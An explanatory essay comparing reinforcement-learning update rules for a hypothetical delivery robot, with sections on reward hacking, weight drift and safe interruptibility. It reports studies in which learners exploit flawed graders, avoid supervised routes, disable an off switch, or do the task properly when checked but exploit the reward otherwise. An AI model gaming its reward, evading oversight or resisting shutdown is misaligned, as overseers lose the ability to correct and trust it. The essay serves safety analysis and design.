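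Automatic graders still wrongly accept some empty answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports a language-model experiment in which 88% of the answers the grader wrongly accepted were empty, and training collapsed in five of ten runs.

The fault is harder to notice when real performance also improves. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from Robometer, a model that judges success from camera images. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but failures from opening the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. With rewards based on the true state of the simulator, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change within the margin of error. On a physical arm, training with Robometer raised wrong-drawer failures from 8.3% of trials to 24.2%.

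Robometer had looked reliable beforehand because it scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time. But most failures were easy to recognise because the arm achieved very little. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance. Luo and colleagues explain that training makes an outcome more common if it scores above the outcomes it can replace, and opening the wrong drawer scored far above doing nothing useful.

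Designers can apply this rule before a system starts learning by sorting recorded failures by type and looking for any type that scores well above the average run. Luo and colleagues used it to predict which of three arrangements of blocks would lead a robot to stack the wrong block, and training raised that error from 20% to 69% in the predicted arrangement only. As a remedy, they redrew the camera images with every object the instruction did not mention back in its original place, so that opening the wrong drawer earned no reward. Success then rose by 14.1 points and wrong-drawer failures by 1.9.

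Closing loopholes one at a time is less reliable. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), blocking two of three known exploits led the model to concentrate on the third. Training with a correct reward cut exploitation to 3%, but when the flawed reward returned, sustained exploitation reappeared after 22 training steps, compared with 164 the first time. An operator who fixes a faulty score should therefore also restore the model's weights from before it was trained on that score.

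A system with a few fixed policies has less room for such exploits, because it can only favour a policy that someone has already written. KnowLang's option of assembling new action sequences leaves more room for them. In either case, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises engineers to log real measures of the task separately from the reward. The delivery robot could log how many loads people at B actually received, without ever using that count to update its weights.

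## Recalculating the weights after each outcome

Vassev and colleagues give no formula (an update rule) for computing KnowLang's new weights from the old weights and a new reward. Statisticians, psychologists and control engineers have developed several exact update rules, which differ greatly in how soon the delivery robot stops choosing a blocked route.

If an obstacle permanently blocks route one, each blocked trip produces one failure for route one and then, after the detour, one success for route two, as in the KnowLang example. The robot keeps driving to the obstacle until route two has the higher weight.

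### Counting successes

The simplest rule counts each policy's successes and failures and stores them as a beta distribution, Beta(α, β), as in Thompson sampling. Each success adds 1 to α, each failure adds 1 to β, and the estimated chance of success is α/(α + β). The starting values, called the prior, act like results from imaginary earlier trips. A designer who trusts route one might start it at Beta(9, 1), an estimate of 0.9, and start the untried route two at Beta(1, 1), an estimate of 0.5.

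After k blocked trips, the estimates are 9/(10 + k) for route one and (1 + k)/(2 + k) for route two. They are 0.82 and 0.67 after one blocked trip and tie at 0.75 after two. After three, they are 0.69 and 0.80, so the robot switches to route two.

If a policy's true success rate stays constant, its estimate gets closer to that rate as trials accumulate. *A Parameter-Free Learning Automaton Scheme* (2017) states that the distribution for an action's success rate shrinks to a single point at the true rate if the number of trials of that action grows without limit. The choice rule decides which policies the robot tries, so counting outcomes cannot by itself ensure that the robot keeps trying each policy.

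### Learning automata

A learning automaton stores selection weights instead of success estimates. It draws an action at random according to the weights, observes success or failure, and adjusts the weights. Narendra and Thathachar (1974), in *Learning Automata*, compare the automaton to a student who picks one of several answers and then hears "right" or "wrong" from a teacher who is sometimes mistaken.

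Such rules began in mathematical psychology, where Bush and Mosteller used them in the 1950s to model learning in living things. In the Soviet Union, Tsetlin published work on simple automata in random environments in 1961, and Varshavskii and Vorontsova gave them adjustable probabilities in 1963. American control engineers soon adopted the idea. By 1974, Narendra and two colleagues were applying it to routing calls in a large telephone network in British Columbia.

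The best-known rules are linear. *Extended Distributed Learning Automata* (2013) gives them for r actions. If policy i succeeds, its weight rises and every other weight shrinks in proportion:

pᵢ ← pᵢ + a(1 − pᵢ)  and  pⱼ ← (1 − a)pⱼ

If policy i fails, its weight shrinks and the others share what it loses:

pᵢ ← (1 − b)pᵢ  and  pⱼ ← (1 − b)pⱼ + b/(r − 1)

The step sizes a and b are numbers between 0 and 1. Setting a = b gives the linear reward-penalty rule, and setting b = 0 gives linear reward-inaction, which ignores failures. Reward-ε-penalty is a compromise that makes b much smaller than a.

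Suppose the robot starts with weights of 0.9 for route one and 0.1 for route two, and uses a step of 0.1. Under reward-penalty, the failure of route one multiplies its weight by 0.9, and the success of route two multiplies it by 0.9 again. Route one's weight falls to 0.73, 0.59 and then 0.48, so the robot switches after three blocked trips. Under reward-inaction, only the success changes the weights. Route one's weight falls to 0.81, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59, 0.53 and then 0.48, so the robot switches after six trips.

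### Where the two automaton rules end up

Reward-penalty never settles. Suppose nothing blocks either route, and route one fails on 5% of trips and route two on 10%. The weights keep fluctuating, and route one's average weight approaches

c₂/(c₁ + c₂) = 0.10/0.15 ≈ 0.67

where c₁ and c₂ are the failure rates. A robot that draws its route from these weights still takes the worse route on a third of its trips. It fails on 6.7% of trips, compared with 5% if it always took route one and 7.5% if it chose by tossing a coin. Narendra and Thathachar call a rule "expedient" if it beats random choice in this way. The starting weights do not affect the long-run average, so a designer's bad guess eventually stops mattering.

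Reward-inaction does settle with probability 1, with one weight going to 1 and the rest to 0, but it can settle on the wrong policy. A few early successes on the worse route make the robot choose it more often, which produces more successes there, and failures never lower its weight. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* notes that a small enough step makes this mistake as unlikely as desired.

Norman found tight bounds on the probability of a wrong result in 1968. For two routes that start with equal weights, an approximation of the same form is

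P(wrong) ≈ 1/(1 + (d₁/d₂)^(1/a))

where d₁ is the better route's success rate and d₂ the worse one's. With rates of 95% and 90% and a step of 0.1, the robot settles on the worse route about 37% of the time. A step of 0.01 reduces this to about 0.4%. The starting weights matter too. If the designer gives the worse route 0.9, the robot ends up there about 84% of the time with a step of 0.1 and still about 34% of the time with a step of 0.01.

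Reward-inaction can settle on the wrong action. Engineers at first reported that it always finds the best one, and Narendra and Thathachar corrected this error, which also appeared in some of Narendra's work. The engineers had argued that if the best action's weight rises on average at every step, it must reach 1. But the average can keep rising and level off at, say, 0.63, with 63% of robots always taking the right route and 37% always taking the wrong one.

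Pursuit learning keeps both an estimate of each action's success rate, based on counts of past successes, and a set of selection weights. After every trial, it moves the weights a little towards the action with the highest estimated success rate. *On epsilon-optimality of the pursuit learning algorithm* (2011) identified a gap in the earlier convergence proofs and supplied a new proof.

The results for reward-penalty and reward-inaction assume that the system chooses its actions at random according to the current weights. They do not apply to KnowLang's robot, which chooses the action with the highest weight.

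### The softmax gradient rule

Another rule stores a preference θᵢ for each policy, which can be any number, and uses softmax to turn the preferences into selection weights πᵢ = exp(θᵢ)/Σ exp(θⱼ). After policy i earns a reward R, the update is

θᵢ ← θᵢ + ηR(1 − πᵢ)  and  θⱼ ← θⱼ − ηRπⱼ

The step size is η. On average, the update moves the preferences along the gradient, the direction in which expected reward rises fastest.

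The robot's starting weights of 0.9 and 0.1 correspond to a difference of ln 9, or about 2.2, between the two preferences. With η = 0.1, the first blocked trip lowers route one's weight only to 0.88, and the robot needs 16 blocked trips to switch. If a failure earns 0, it changes nothing, as under reward-inaction. Many versions subtract the average reward from R, so that a failure counts as a negative reward and lowers the policy's preference.

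This rule has a better long-run guarantee than reward-inaction. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) gave the first proof that it converges to the best action with a constant step size, and *Small steps no more* (2025) extended the result to every constant step size.

The two rules differ in how quickly they shrink the other weights. Under reward-inaction with a step of 0.1, 100 successes in a row on route one reduce route two's weight from 0.1 to 0.000003. Each success shrinks the weight by the same factor, so route two's chances of selection over all future trips add up to a finite number, and the robot may never take it again. Under the softmax rule, the same 100 successes leave route two with a weight of 0.034, which then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trips. The sum of 1/n grows without limit, so the robot keeps returning to route two, but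 less and less often.

Converging eventually may still take too long to be useful. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) shows that the total loss from poor choices grows only with the logarithm of the number of trips if the step is small enough. *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (2026) adapts the result to separate trials, such as the robot's trips. There, the step should be at most about

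Δ_min²/(Δ_max log n)

where Δ_min and Δ_max are the smallest and largest gaps between the best policy's average reward and another's. Apart from constant factors, for 1,000 trips and two routes with success rates of 95% and 90%, this is about 0.007. A third route that works on 15% of trips would reduce it to about 0.0005. The designer cannot calculate the right step in advance, because it depends on the success rates that the robot is supposed to learn.

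### How a good record delays the switch

A long run of successes on route one before the obstacle appears affects the rules very differently. The table gives, for each rule, the number of blocked trips before route two has the higher weight.

| Update rule | From the starting weights | After 100 successes on route one | After 10,000 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success counting | 3 | 10 | 100 |
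| Reward-penalty, step 0.1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Reward-inaction, step 0.1 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Softmax gradient, step 0.1 | 16 | 22 | 43 |

For success counting, the condition 9/(10 + k) < (1 + k)/(2 + k) simplifies to (k + 1)² > 9. In general, the robot switches when (k + 1)² exceeds route one's α, which is 9 at the start, 109 after 100 successes and 10,009 after 10,000. The number of wasted trips grows with the square root of the number of route one's past successes.

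This inertia is useful when failures are due to bad luck. A route with 10,000 successes probably still works after three failures, so abandoning it would often be a mistake. But if a wall now blocks the corridor, the old successes no longer predict whether the route works, and the robot drives to the wall 100 times.

The automaton rules have almost no inertia because a weight cannot rise above 1. After about 50 successes, route one's weight is practically 1, and further successes barely change it. Tsetlin's early automaton limited its memory more directly, with a fixed number of states for each action. It moved one state deeper after a success and one state back after a failure, and changed its action when it ran out of states. With five states per route, the robot would leave route one after at most five failures in a row, however many times the route had succeeded before.

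All the figures in the table depend on the detour, which gives route two a success on every blocked trip. Suppose the robot instead calls a person to collect the load whenever it meets the obstacle. Under success counting, route two's estimate stays at 0.5, so route one must fail 9 times to fall below it, or 109 times after 100 earlier successes. Under reward-penalty, 6 or 7 failures are enough. A robot that uses reward-inaction and always takes the route with the highest weight never switches, because no success ever changes its weights. If it draws its route at random, then after 100 earlier successes it tries route two about once in 376,000 trips, compared with once in 29 under the softmax rule.

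### Learning from sequences of choices

None of these rules can handle the steep ramp on route one, which drains the battery for the next trip. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, stores a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. After the action earns r and leads to state s′, the update is

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here α is the step size, not the count in the beta distribution, and γ is the discount factor. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the new state, so the new target includes the system's estimate of the best value it can obtain from that state.

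Suppose the robot works in shifts of two trips, all values start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. As before, route one earns 10 points and then nothing, while route two earns 7 on each trip. After one shift starting with each route, route one has a value of 5 and route two has 3.5, because the robot has not yet learned the value of a charged battery. After two shifts starting with each route, the values are 7.5 and 6.8. After three, they are 8.8 and 9.3, so route two now has the higher value. The values eventually approach 10 and 13.3, the correct totals for the two trips.

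SARSA, which Rummery and Niranjan proposed in 1994, replaces the maximum with the value of the action that the system actually takes next:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The difference matters when exploratory actions can score badly. Suppose that on 10% of second trips with a charged battery, the robot tries a shortcut that ruins its load and scores −50. Q-learning still gives route two a value of 13.3, because it counts only the best second trip, which scores 7. SARSA averages over the trips the robot actually makes and gives 7 + 0.9 × (0.9 × 7 − 0.1 × 50), or about 8.2, so it ranks route one higher, at 10. SARSA's value is correct until the robot stops exploring in this way, after which Q-learning's is correct.

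Watkins and Peter Dayan published a proof in 1992 that Q-learning finds the best actions in any finite Markov decision process if the system tries every action in every state infinitely often and its step size shrinks towards zero at a suitable rate. SARSA must also reduce its exploration towards zero, since its values otherwise include the losses from exploring. These conditions are much harder to meet for a robot with 10 battery levels, 20 locations and 5 actions, which has 1,000 values to learn, than for a choice between two routes.

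### Choosing the step size

Most of these rules are versions of one formula:

new value = old value + step × (target − old value)

In success counting, the target is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the step is 1 divided by the number of real and imaginary trips so far, including the new one. For route one, the first step is 1/11, and after 100 successes the next step is 1/111. The shrinking step makes the estimate steadily more accurate but causes the inertia. A fixed step of 0.1 keeps the system responsive, but a single unlucky failure lowers an estimate of 0.9 to 0.81, however many trips came before it.

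Narendra and Thathachar call this the classical problem of speed versus accuracy. For reward-inaction, reducing the step from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the chance of settling on the wrong route from 37% to 0.4% when both routes start with equal weights. But the robot then needs 59 blocked trips to abandon route one, instead of 6. As a partial remedy, they suggest a hybrid that uses different formulas in different ranges of the weights, because the rules that settle usually slow down near their final values.

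The step also has to suit the amount of experience each update represents. KnowLang recalculates its weights after every action, and a trip may consist of several. If a delivery has five actions and each success updates the route's weight with a step of 0.1, the whole trip is equivalent to one step of 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41. Dividing the same route into ten smaller actions would raise this to 0.65, although the robot would have learned nothing more.

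### Forgetting old evidence

Rules that settle are a problem if success rates can change. Narendra and Thathachar report that such rules tend to lock on to one action and lose the ability to switch. Reward-penalty copes better if the environment changes slowly. For rules that settle, they mention two fixes, which are resetting all the weights to equal values at regular intervals or keeping every weight away from 0 and 1. If route two had a minimum weight of 0.05, a robot that draws its routes at random would keep taking it on about one trip in 20 indefinitely.

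A robot that counts successes can gradually reduce the influence of old trips. Before recording each trip, it multiplies all its past counts, but not the prior, by a discount such as 0.95. At 0.95, a trip loses half its influence after about 14 more trips, and the counts for a route never total more than 20. With a prior of Beta(1, 1) for both routes, the robot switches after four blocked trips, whether route one had 100 earlier successes or 10,000.

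Discounting keeps the estimate noisy however long the robot runs. If route one succeeds on 90% of trips, an estimate from an ordinary count of 1,000 trips is typically off by about 1 percentage point. The discounted estimate is typically off by about 5 points, so it cannot reliably rank two routes whose success rates differ by 5 points. Discounting also erases the record of a route that the robot has stopped using, and the estimate drifts back towards 0.5. This is partly an advantage, because an old failure should not count against route one forever, and a choice rule that explores will eventually try the route again.

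A sliding window uses only the most recent outcomes, for example the last 20 for each route. It also needs four blocked trips to switch after a long good record. Its estimate for a route that succeeds 90% of the time is typically off by about 7 percentage points, and the system has to store each outcome separately. The current weights are easy to explain because the window has a definite cutoff. But rare events usually fall outside it. A failure that happens once in 1,000 trips is absent from a 20-trip window 98% of the time.

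### Detecting a change

A system that can detect change does not need to forget old results constantly. It keeps its full record until recent results no longer fit it, and then starts again. Narendra and Thathachar describe work by Jarvis, who used a pattern recogniser to detect changes in the environment while a reward-penalty automaton searched for the best setting.

A very simple detector would reset route one's record to Beta(1, 1) after three failures in a row, so it would detect a complete block in three trips. By then route two has at least three recent successes and an estimate of about 0.8, compared with 0.5 for route one, so the robot switches even if route one had succeeded 10,000 times before.

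Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If f is the failure rate, the average wait for three failures in a row is (1 − f³)/(f³(1 − f)) trips. This is 14 trips if the success rate drops to 50%, but 155 if it drops only to 80%. If the success rate stays at 90%, the detector raises a false alarm about once in 1,110 trips and erases a record that is still valid. A detector that needs only two failures in a row reacts sooner but raises a false alarm about once in 110 trips.

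### Separate records for separate conditions

Some changes repeat on a schedule. For example, cleaners might block route one from eight to nine every morning, one of the robot's eight working hours. A single count gives route one a success rate of about 88%. If route two succeeds on 80% of trips, the robot keeps choosing route one and meets the cleaners every day. With a discounted count, the robot would have to fail several trips each morning before it switched to route two, and it would then have to switch back.

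Separate records for each hour solve this. For environments that repeat with a known period, Narendra and Thathachar describe dividing the period into intervals and giving each its own automaton, which then faces constant conditions. If the period is unknown, a higher-level automaton can learn it. It picks a possible period, runs the lower-level automata for one cycle, and uses their average result as its reward. This arrangement found the true period in simulations by Narendra and Viswanathan.

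Splitting the evidence into separate records makes each estimate noisier. If a route succeeds 90% of the time, an estimate from 240 trips is typically off by about 2 percentage points. If the robot spreads those trips evenly over eight hourly records, each has 30 trips and its estimate is typically off by 5 or 6 points. Separate records are worthwhile when success rates differ between conditions by more than that and the system can tell the conditions apart, as the web server REX did with its four types of traffic. Discounting old outcomes suits gradual changes such as worn wheels, and change detection suits rare, abrupt ones such as a new wall.

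### Sharing weight among policies

Selection weights have to add up to 1, so a result for one policy changes the weights of all the others. Suppose three routes have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first succeeds. With a step of 0.1, the weights become 0.64, 0.27 and 0.09. The second and third routes lose weight although the robot has learned nothing about them. If the first route fails instead, the reward-penalty rule gives 0.54, 0.32 and 0.14. The third route gains twice as much as the second, because the rule pushes the untried routes towards equal shares.

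Narendra and Thathachar present a theorem that a rule lowers the expected failure rate at every step, in every constant environment, only if it changes the weights of all the unchosen actions by the same proportion. Reward-inaction meets this condition but reward-penalty does not, which helps to explain why reward-penalty continues to choose poor actions.

Success estimates do not have this problem, since each has its own record. They also make it easy to add a policy, because a new route three starts with Beta(1, 1) and the other estimates stay the same.

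With selection weights, the designer has to take the new policy's share from the existing policies. If route three gets a weight of 0.1, multiplying the old weights of 0.9 and 0.1 by 0.9 gives 0.81 and 0.09, which preserves their ratio. A starting weight of 0 would be a mistake under reward-inaction, because the robot would never draw the new route, and each success of another route would multiply the new route's weight by 0.9, leaving it at 0.

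A less obvious problem with the softmax rule is that the same existing weights can lead to different weights for a new policy. Preferences of 2.2 and 0 give the same weights, 0.9 and 0.1, as preferences of 1.1 and −1.1. But a new policy with a preference of 0 would get a weight of 0.09 in the first case and 0.23 in the second. Learning does not remove the difference, because each update leaves the sum of the preferences unchanged, as *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) shows. The designer should therefore choose the new policy's weight first and calculate its preference from that.

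Having many options to choose from also slows learning. If a robot has five settings with four values each, a single automaton needs 4⁵ = 1,024 weights. Narendra and Thathachar suggest using one automaton per setting and giving them all the same reward, which reduces the total to 20 weights. This works if the reward has a single peak. Otherwise the automata may settle on a combination that can't be improved by changing any one setting, even though a better combination exists.

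### Which rules fit KnowLang's numbers

Besides moving the weights by a fixed amount and keeping a shared success count, three other rules can match KnowLang's published weights for the two routes. With suitable settings, each gives 0.8 and 0.2 after one blocked trip and later reaches 0.4 and 0.6, rounded to one decimal place.

| Rule | Setting | Blocked trips until the switch | Blocked trips until 0.4 and 0.6 |
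|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount | 0.1 per blocked trip | 5 | 5 |
| Shared success count | 9 and 1 imaginary successes | 9 | 11 |
| Reward-inaction | step of 0.111 | 5 | 6 |
| Reward-penalty | step of 0.0572 | 5 | 6 |
| Softmax gradient | step of 0.45 | 4 | 4 |

*E-Optimal Discretized Linear Reward-Penalty Learning Automata* (Oommen and Christensen, 1987) studies a family of automata that resembles this use of a fixed amount. These automata's weights can take only a limited set of values, which speeds up convergence and requires less of the random number generator.

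Two of the settings used earlier do not fit. Success counting with a prior of Beta(1, 1) starts route two at 0.5 instead of 0.1. Reward-penalty with a step of 0.1 lowers route one too far, to 0.73, after one blocked trip. Separate success counts fit if route two starts with Beta(1, 9), because the estimates after one blocked trip are then 9/11 and 2/11. These add up to 1 only because each blocked trip adds one outcome to both records. A single success on route one from the starting values would give 10/11 and 1/10, which add up to about 1.01.

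None of these rules keeps the detour's weight at 0.9 throughout. For example, counting successes from a Beta(9, 1) prior would raise it to 0.95 by the eleventh blocked trip. Vassev and colleagues may have left the weight unchanged to keep the example short.

An engineer could distinguish the shared count from the other rules by recording how many blocked trips came before the switch. With the settings in the table, reward-penalty and reward-inaction have almost identical weights after every blocked trip, so this record would not tell them apart. The engineer would have to check the weights after the robot fails on route one and before it completes the detour.

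## How weights drift into unsafe behaviour

Weight drift is the cumulative change in the weights during operation, away from the values that engineers tested or approved. Learning is meant to cause some drift, as when the delivery robot abandons a blocked route. Drift becomes dangerous when the weights start to favour a policy that harms people more often, which can happen even if every component works as designed.

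### Tests that describe earlier weights

In the earlier example, inspectors approved the robot when its weights were 0.9 for route one, which has 1 collision per 1,000 trips, and 0.1 for route two, which has 10. The weights later moved to 0.4 and 0.6. How the risk grows depends on the choice rule. If the robot always takes the route with the higher weight, the collision rate stays the same while route one's weight falls from 0.9 to 0.51, then jumps tenfold once route two's weight is higher. If the robot chooses routes in proportion to their weights, the rate climbs steadily from 1.9 to 6.4 collisions per 1,000 trips.

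The original tests also reveal little about the neglected route. In 1,000 test trips, the first robot never takes route two. The second takes it about 100 times and has a 37% chance of completing all of those trips without a collision.

In *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of self-improving robots, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) conclude that engineers can reuse safety evidence only while its assumptions still hold, so they need to recheck the safeguards affected by each update the robot keeps. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) adds that a test can miss drift even if it records every update, because the criterion for accepting updates may have changed too. For example, if managers shorten the delivery deadline from 20 minutes to 15, careful trips start to count as failures, and engineers can't tell from a log of the weights alone why the weights changed.

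The clearest sign of drift in the logs is a change in how often a policy is chosen in each situation, compared with the tests. If the system always chooses the policy with the highest weight, this frequency stays constant until another policy's weight becomes the highest, so engineers also need to watch the gap between the two highest weights.

### The hot stove effect

A system may never retry a policy that fails early by bad luck. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. They proposed it to explain why people and organisations seem to avoid risk and resist change.

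Suppose a robot has a long record on route one, which succeeds on 80% of trips. Engineers then open route two, whose true success rate is 95%. The robot tries route two once and from then on takes whichever route has the higher average success rate. In 5% of cases the first trip fails, which leaves route two with an average of 0%, and the robot never takes it again. If the first trip succeeds but the second fails, the average drops to 50%, and the robot also stops taking route two.

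More generally, the robot leaves route two as soon as it has had fewer than four successes there for every failure. This happens in about 21% of cases, and in about 19% it happens within the first four trips. About one robot in five therefore ends up permanently on the worse route, where it fails on 200 trips in 1,000 instead of 50.

The opposite mistake, overrating a route, corrects itself because the robot keeps taking that route and collecting evidence about it, whereas it stops collecting evidence about a route it underrates. For example, the 95% route may have the long record while the new one works only 80% of the time. If the first trip on the new route succeeds, its average is 1 and the robot switches to it. The new route's first failure comes after about five trips on average, and that failure sends the robot back unless at least 19 successes came before it.

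Exploration reduces this bias but does not remove it. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias persists even when a learner tries an apparently inferior option less often instead of abandoning it. For example, if the robot makes ten more trips by route two after a first success but only one more after a first failure, its final estimates average 0.93 instead of 0.95. Denrell also proved that most Bayesian learners underestimate an option's value. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) found the same tendency in simulations of greedy choice, epsilon-greedy, an upper confidence bound rule and Thompson sampling.

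The hot stove effect can also protect a robot by steering it away from policies that really are bad. It is unsafe when the robot abandons a policy that was safer than the ones it kept using. In the logs, such a policy has a low estimate based on very few trials and has not been tried for a long time.

### Precautions that seldom show a benefit

At a blind corner, the delivery robot can stop and look or drive straight through. Stopping makes 7% of deliveries late. Driving through makes 2% late, but the robot hits someone once in 2,000 passes. The robot counts a late delivery as a failure. It starts with a weight of 0.9 for stopping, chooses between the two policies at random according to their weights, and updates the weights using the linear reward-penalty rule with a step of 0.1.

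On average, the weight for stopping falls below 0.5 after about 100 trips and reaches 0.27 after 300. By then the robot has driven through the corner about 163 times, and there is a 92% chance that it has hit nobody, in which case its log shows better punctuality and no accidents. Counting a collision as a failure barely helps, because it raises the failure rate for driving through only from 2% to 2.05%. With any score that ignores the severity of harm, an accident has the same effect on the weights as a late delivery.

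The weight for stopping at the corner falls because the log shows the delay on many trips and almost never shows the benefit. When the robot stops and lets someone pass, the log records a slow trip, although the stop may have prevented an injury. Designers can make the benefit visible by logging how often the scanner finds a person at the corner. If that rate stays constant while the weight falls, the robot is dropping a precaution that is still necessary.

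A shield, a separate component that blocks or replaces unsafe actions, can hide this kind of drift. If the shield brakes whenever it detects someone at the corner, driving through looks fast and safe, so its weight rises. The robot then depends on the shield for 73% of its passes instead of 10%, so it has about seven times as many chances to hit someone the shield fails to detect. Zhou and colleagues warn that frequent corrections can conceal an unsafe policy, and advise logging the proposed action separately from the one the robot carried out.

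### Learning to avoid the operator

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If a stopped trip gets a reward of 0, working outside averages only 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though its designers consider the outdoor work more important.

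This bias can also lead a robot away from supervision. Suppose one route passes a reception desk, where staff stop the robot on 10% of trips because it gets too close to people. Another goes through an unwatched basement, where the robot gets just as close to people but nobody stops it. If both routes would otherwise succeed on 95% of trips, counting stops as failures gives an estimated success rate of 0.855 for the first route and 0.95 for the second, so the robot moves to the basement.

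Orseau and Armstrong's solution is to treat a stop as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings. The robot's actual behaviour is then a mixture:

θI · π_stop + (1 − θI) · π

Here π is the learned decision rule, π_stop is the behaviour during a stop (such as standing still), and I is the probability that the current circumstances call for a stop. θ limits how often the robot obeys and rises towards 1 over time. The system is "safely interruptible" if, despite the stops, π approaches the best decision rule for a world in which nobody will interrupt again.

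Q-learning has this property, but SARSA does not. Suppose a system can earn 0.9 per step by staying in one state, or 1 per step by visiting a second state where an operator may force it to take an action that earns 0. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying is worth 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Visiting is worth 1/0.5 = 2 if the operator never intervenes, but at most 1.75 if the operator intervenes at least half the time.

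SARSA uses the forced actions when it updates its values, so it learns to stay where nobody interrupts it. Q-learning uses only the best next action in its updates, so its value for visiting the second state does not fall. Orseau and Armstrong fix SARSA by updating it with an action drawn from its own decision rule instead of the forced one.

The proofs behind this guarantee require the system to keep trying every action in every state, which it cannot do if an operator always stops it in the same place. One of the formulas therefore sets θ, the probability that the robot obeys a stop command, to 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of visits to a state and c is at most 1. If c is 1, the robot still ignores one stop command in ten after 100 visits, which would be unacceptable for an emergency stop. A smaller c makes the robot obey more stop commands but slows its learning about the places where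 people stop it.

The guarantee also depends on how the system records a stop. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) explains that Q-learning is indifferent to stops that override its action. If a shutdown means a return of 0, the system can get a higher return by preventing it. KnowLang's choice between two routes is a single decision with no next action, so Q-learning loses that indifference there. If the log records a stop as a failure of route one, any update rule that responds to failures will lower route one's weight.

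*Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that switching off learning during a stop may not be enough, because longer runs still collect more reward. A system could discover by trial and error that locking a door leads to longer runs, without representing the stop button at all. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) examines systems that learn together, whose joint behaviour can change when some of them are interrupted. For example, stopping one delivery robot may clear a corridor for another, which then overrates that route.

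Langlois and Everitt (2021) showed in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that whether an algorithm ignores interventions depends on the quantity it optimises. The usual explanation had been that it depends on whether the algorithm learns about the behaviour it is currently following, as SARSA does, or about a different one, as Q-learning does. That explanation fails because the repaired SARSA also learns about its own decision rule, yet it ignores interventions as Q-learning does.

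Langlois and Everitt trained four algorithms in a simulated grid where a supervisor could stop the system unless it first disabled its off switch. Q-learning and the repaired SARSA left the switch alone, but ordinary SARSA disabled it, as did an evolution strategy, which searches directly for the behaviour with the highest total reward. In a second grid, a bottle of whisky earned a small reward but made later actions partly random. Only the two algorithms that had disabled the switch avoided the whisky. An algorithm that ignores interventions also ignores damage to its own controls, such as a worn wheel that makes a robot swerve.

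In a third test, a supervisor checked the system's behaviour in a simulation before letting it act on the real task. The evolution strategy learned to do the task properly in the simulation and to exploit a flaw in the reward on the real task. The delivery robot could not learn this, because its table contains only two routes and no policy for deceiving a supervisor, but it can still learn to prefer the basement. The log would then record fewer stops per trip, which looks like an improvement unless engineers also check near misses and the share of trips that an operator could see.

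### Faulty or manipulated feedback

A faulty measurement can reverse the ranking of two policies, however much data the system collects. Suppose route two succeeds on 95% of trips and route one on 90%, but the sensor at B misses 15% of arrivals by route two because the robot comes in through a different door. The recorded success rate for route two is then about 81%, and more trips increase the estimated probability that route one is better.

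The error can also grow as the system acts on it. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (2025) studies evaluators who favour options that resemble past choices, as a hiring committee may favour candidates like its existing members. One simulation has two options with true success rates of 0.4 and 0.6, and multiplies the feedback on each by its share of past choices. If the worse option starts with 80% of past choices, it appears to be worth 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the better one 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. Each further choice of the worse option increases its apparent advantage. Standard bandit algorithms that ignored the bias, including UCB1, often chose the worse option on more than half of 20,000 turns.

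Anyone who can influence the recorded outcomes can change the weights without touching the code. Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* that a manipulated input usually affects a fixed system only until the session ends, while a learning system can store the input and act on it long afterwards.

The number of false reports needed to change the robot's route depends on the update rule. After 10,000 successes, it would take four false reports of a block under the reward-penalty rule and 100 under success counting. Success counting responds more slowly to a real wall, but that slowness also protects against false reports.

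Bad feedback shows up as a growing gap between the recorded rewards and an independent measure, such as a count of the loads that people at B received. If the gap begins on a particular day or comes from one sensor, the feedback is a more likely cause than the policy.

### One robot's error in a shared table

A fleet that shares one table learns faster because every robot learns from every trip, but one robot's errors also affect all the others. Suppose 50 robots each make 20 trips a day, and one robot has a broken scanner that causes it to report every trip by a good route as a failure. If the table pools all successes and failures equally, the route's estimated success rate falls only from 0.95 to 0.93.

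A fixed step makes the estimate much more vulnerable to the broken robot. If each robot uploads its results at the end of the day and the step is 0.1, the broken robot's 20 failures arrive in a row and lower the estimate from 0.95 to 0.12. If that robot uploads last, all 50 robots avoid the route the next morning. The error then persists through the hot stove effect, because robots that avoid the route produce no new results that could correct it.

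Sharing a table also makes the hot stove effect harder to notice. In the example with success rates of 80% and 95%, about a fifth of independent robots abandon the better route, and engineers can see that the robots disagree and investigate. With a shared table, the average loss is the same, but there is a 21% chance that the whole fleet abandons the better route, leaving no robot to show that it works.

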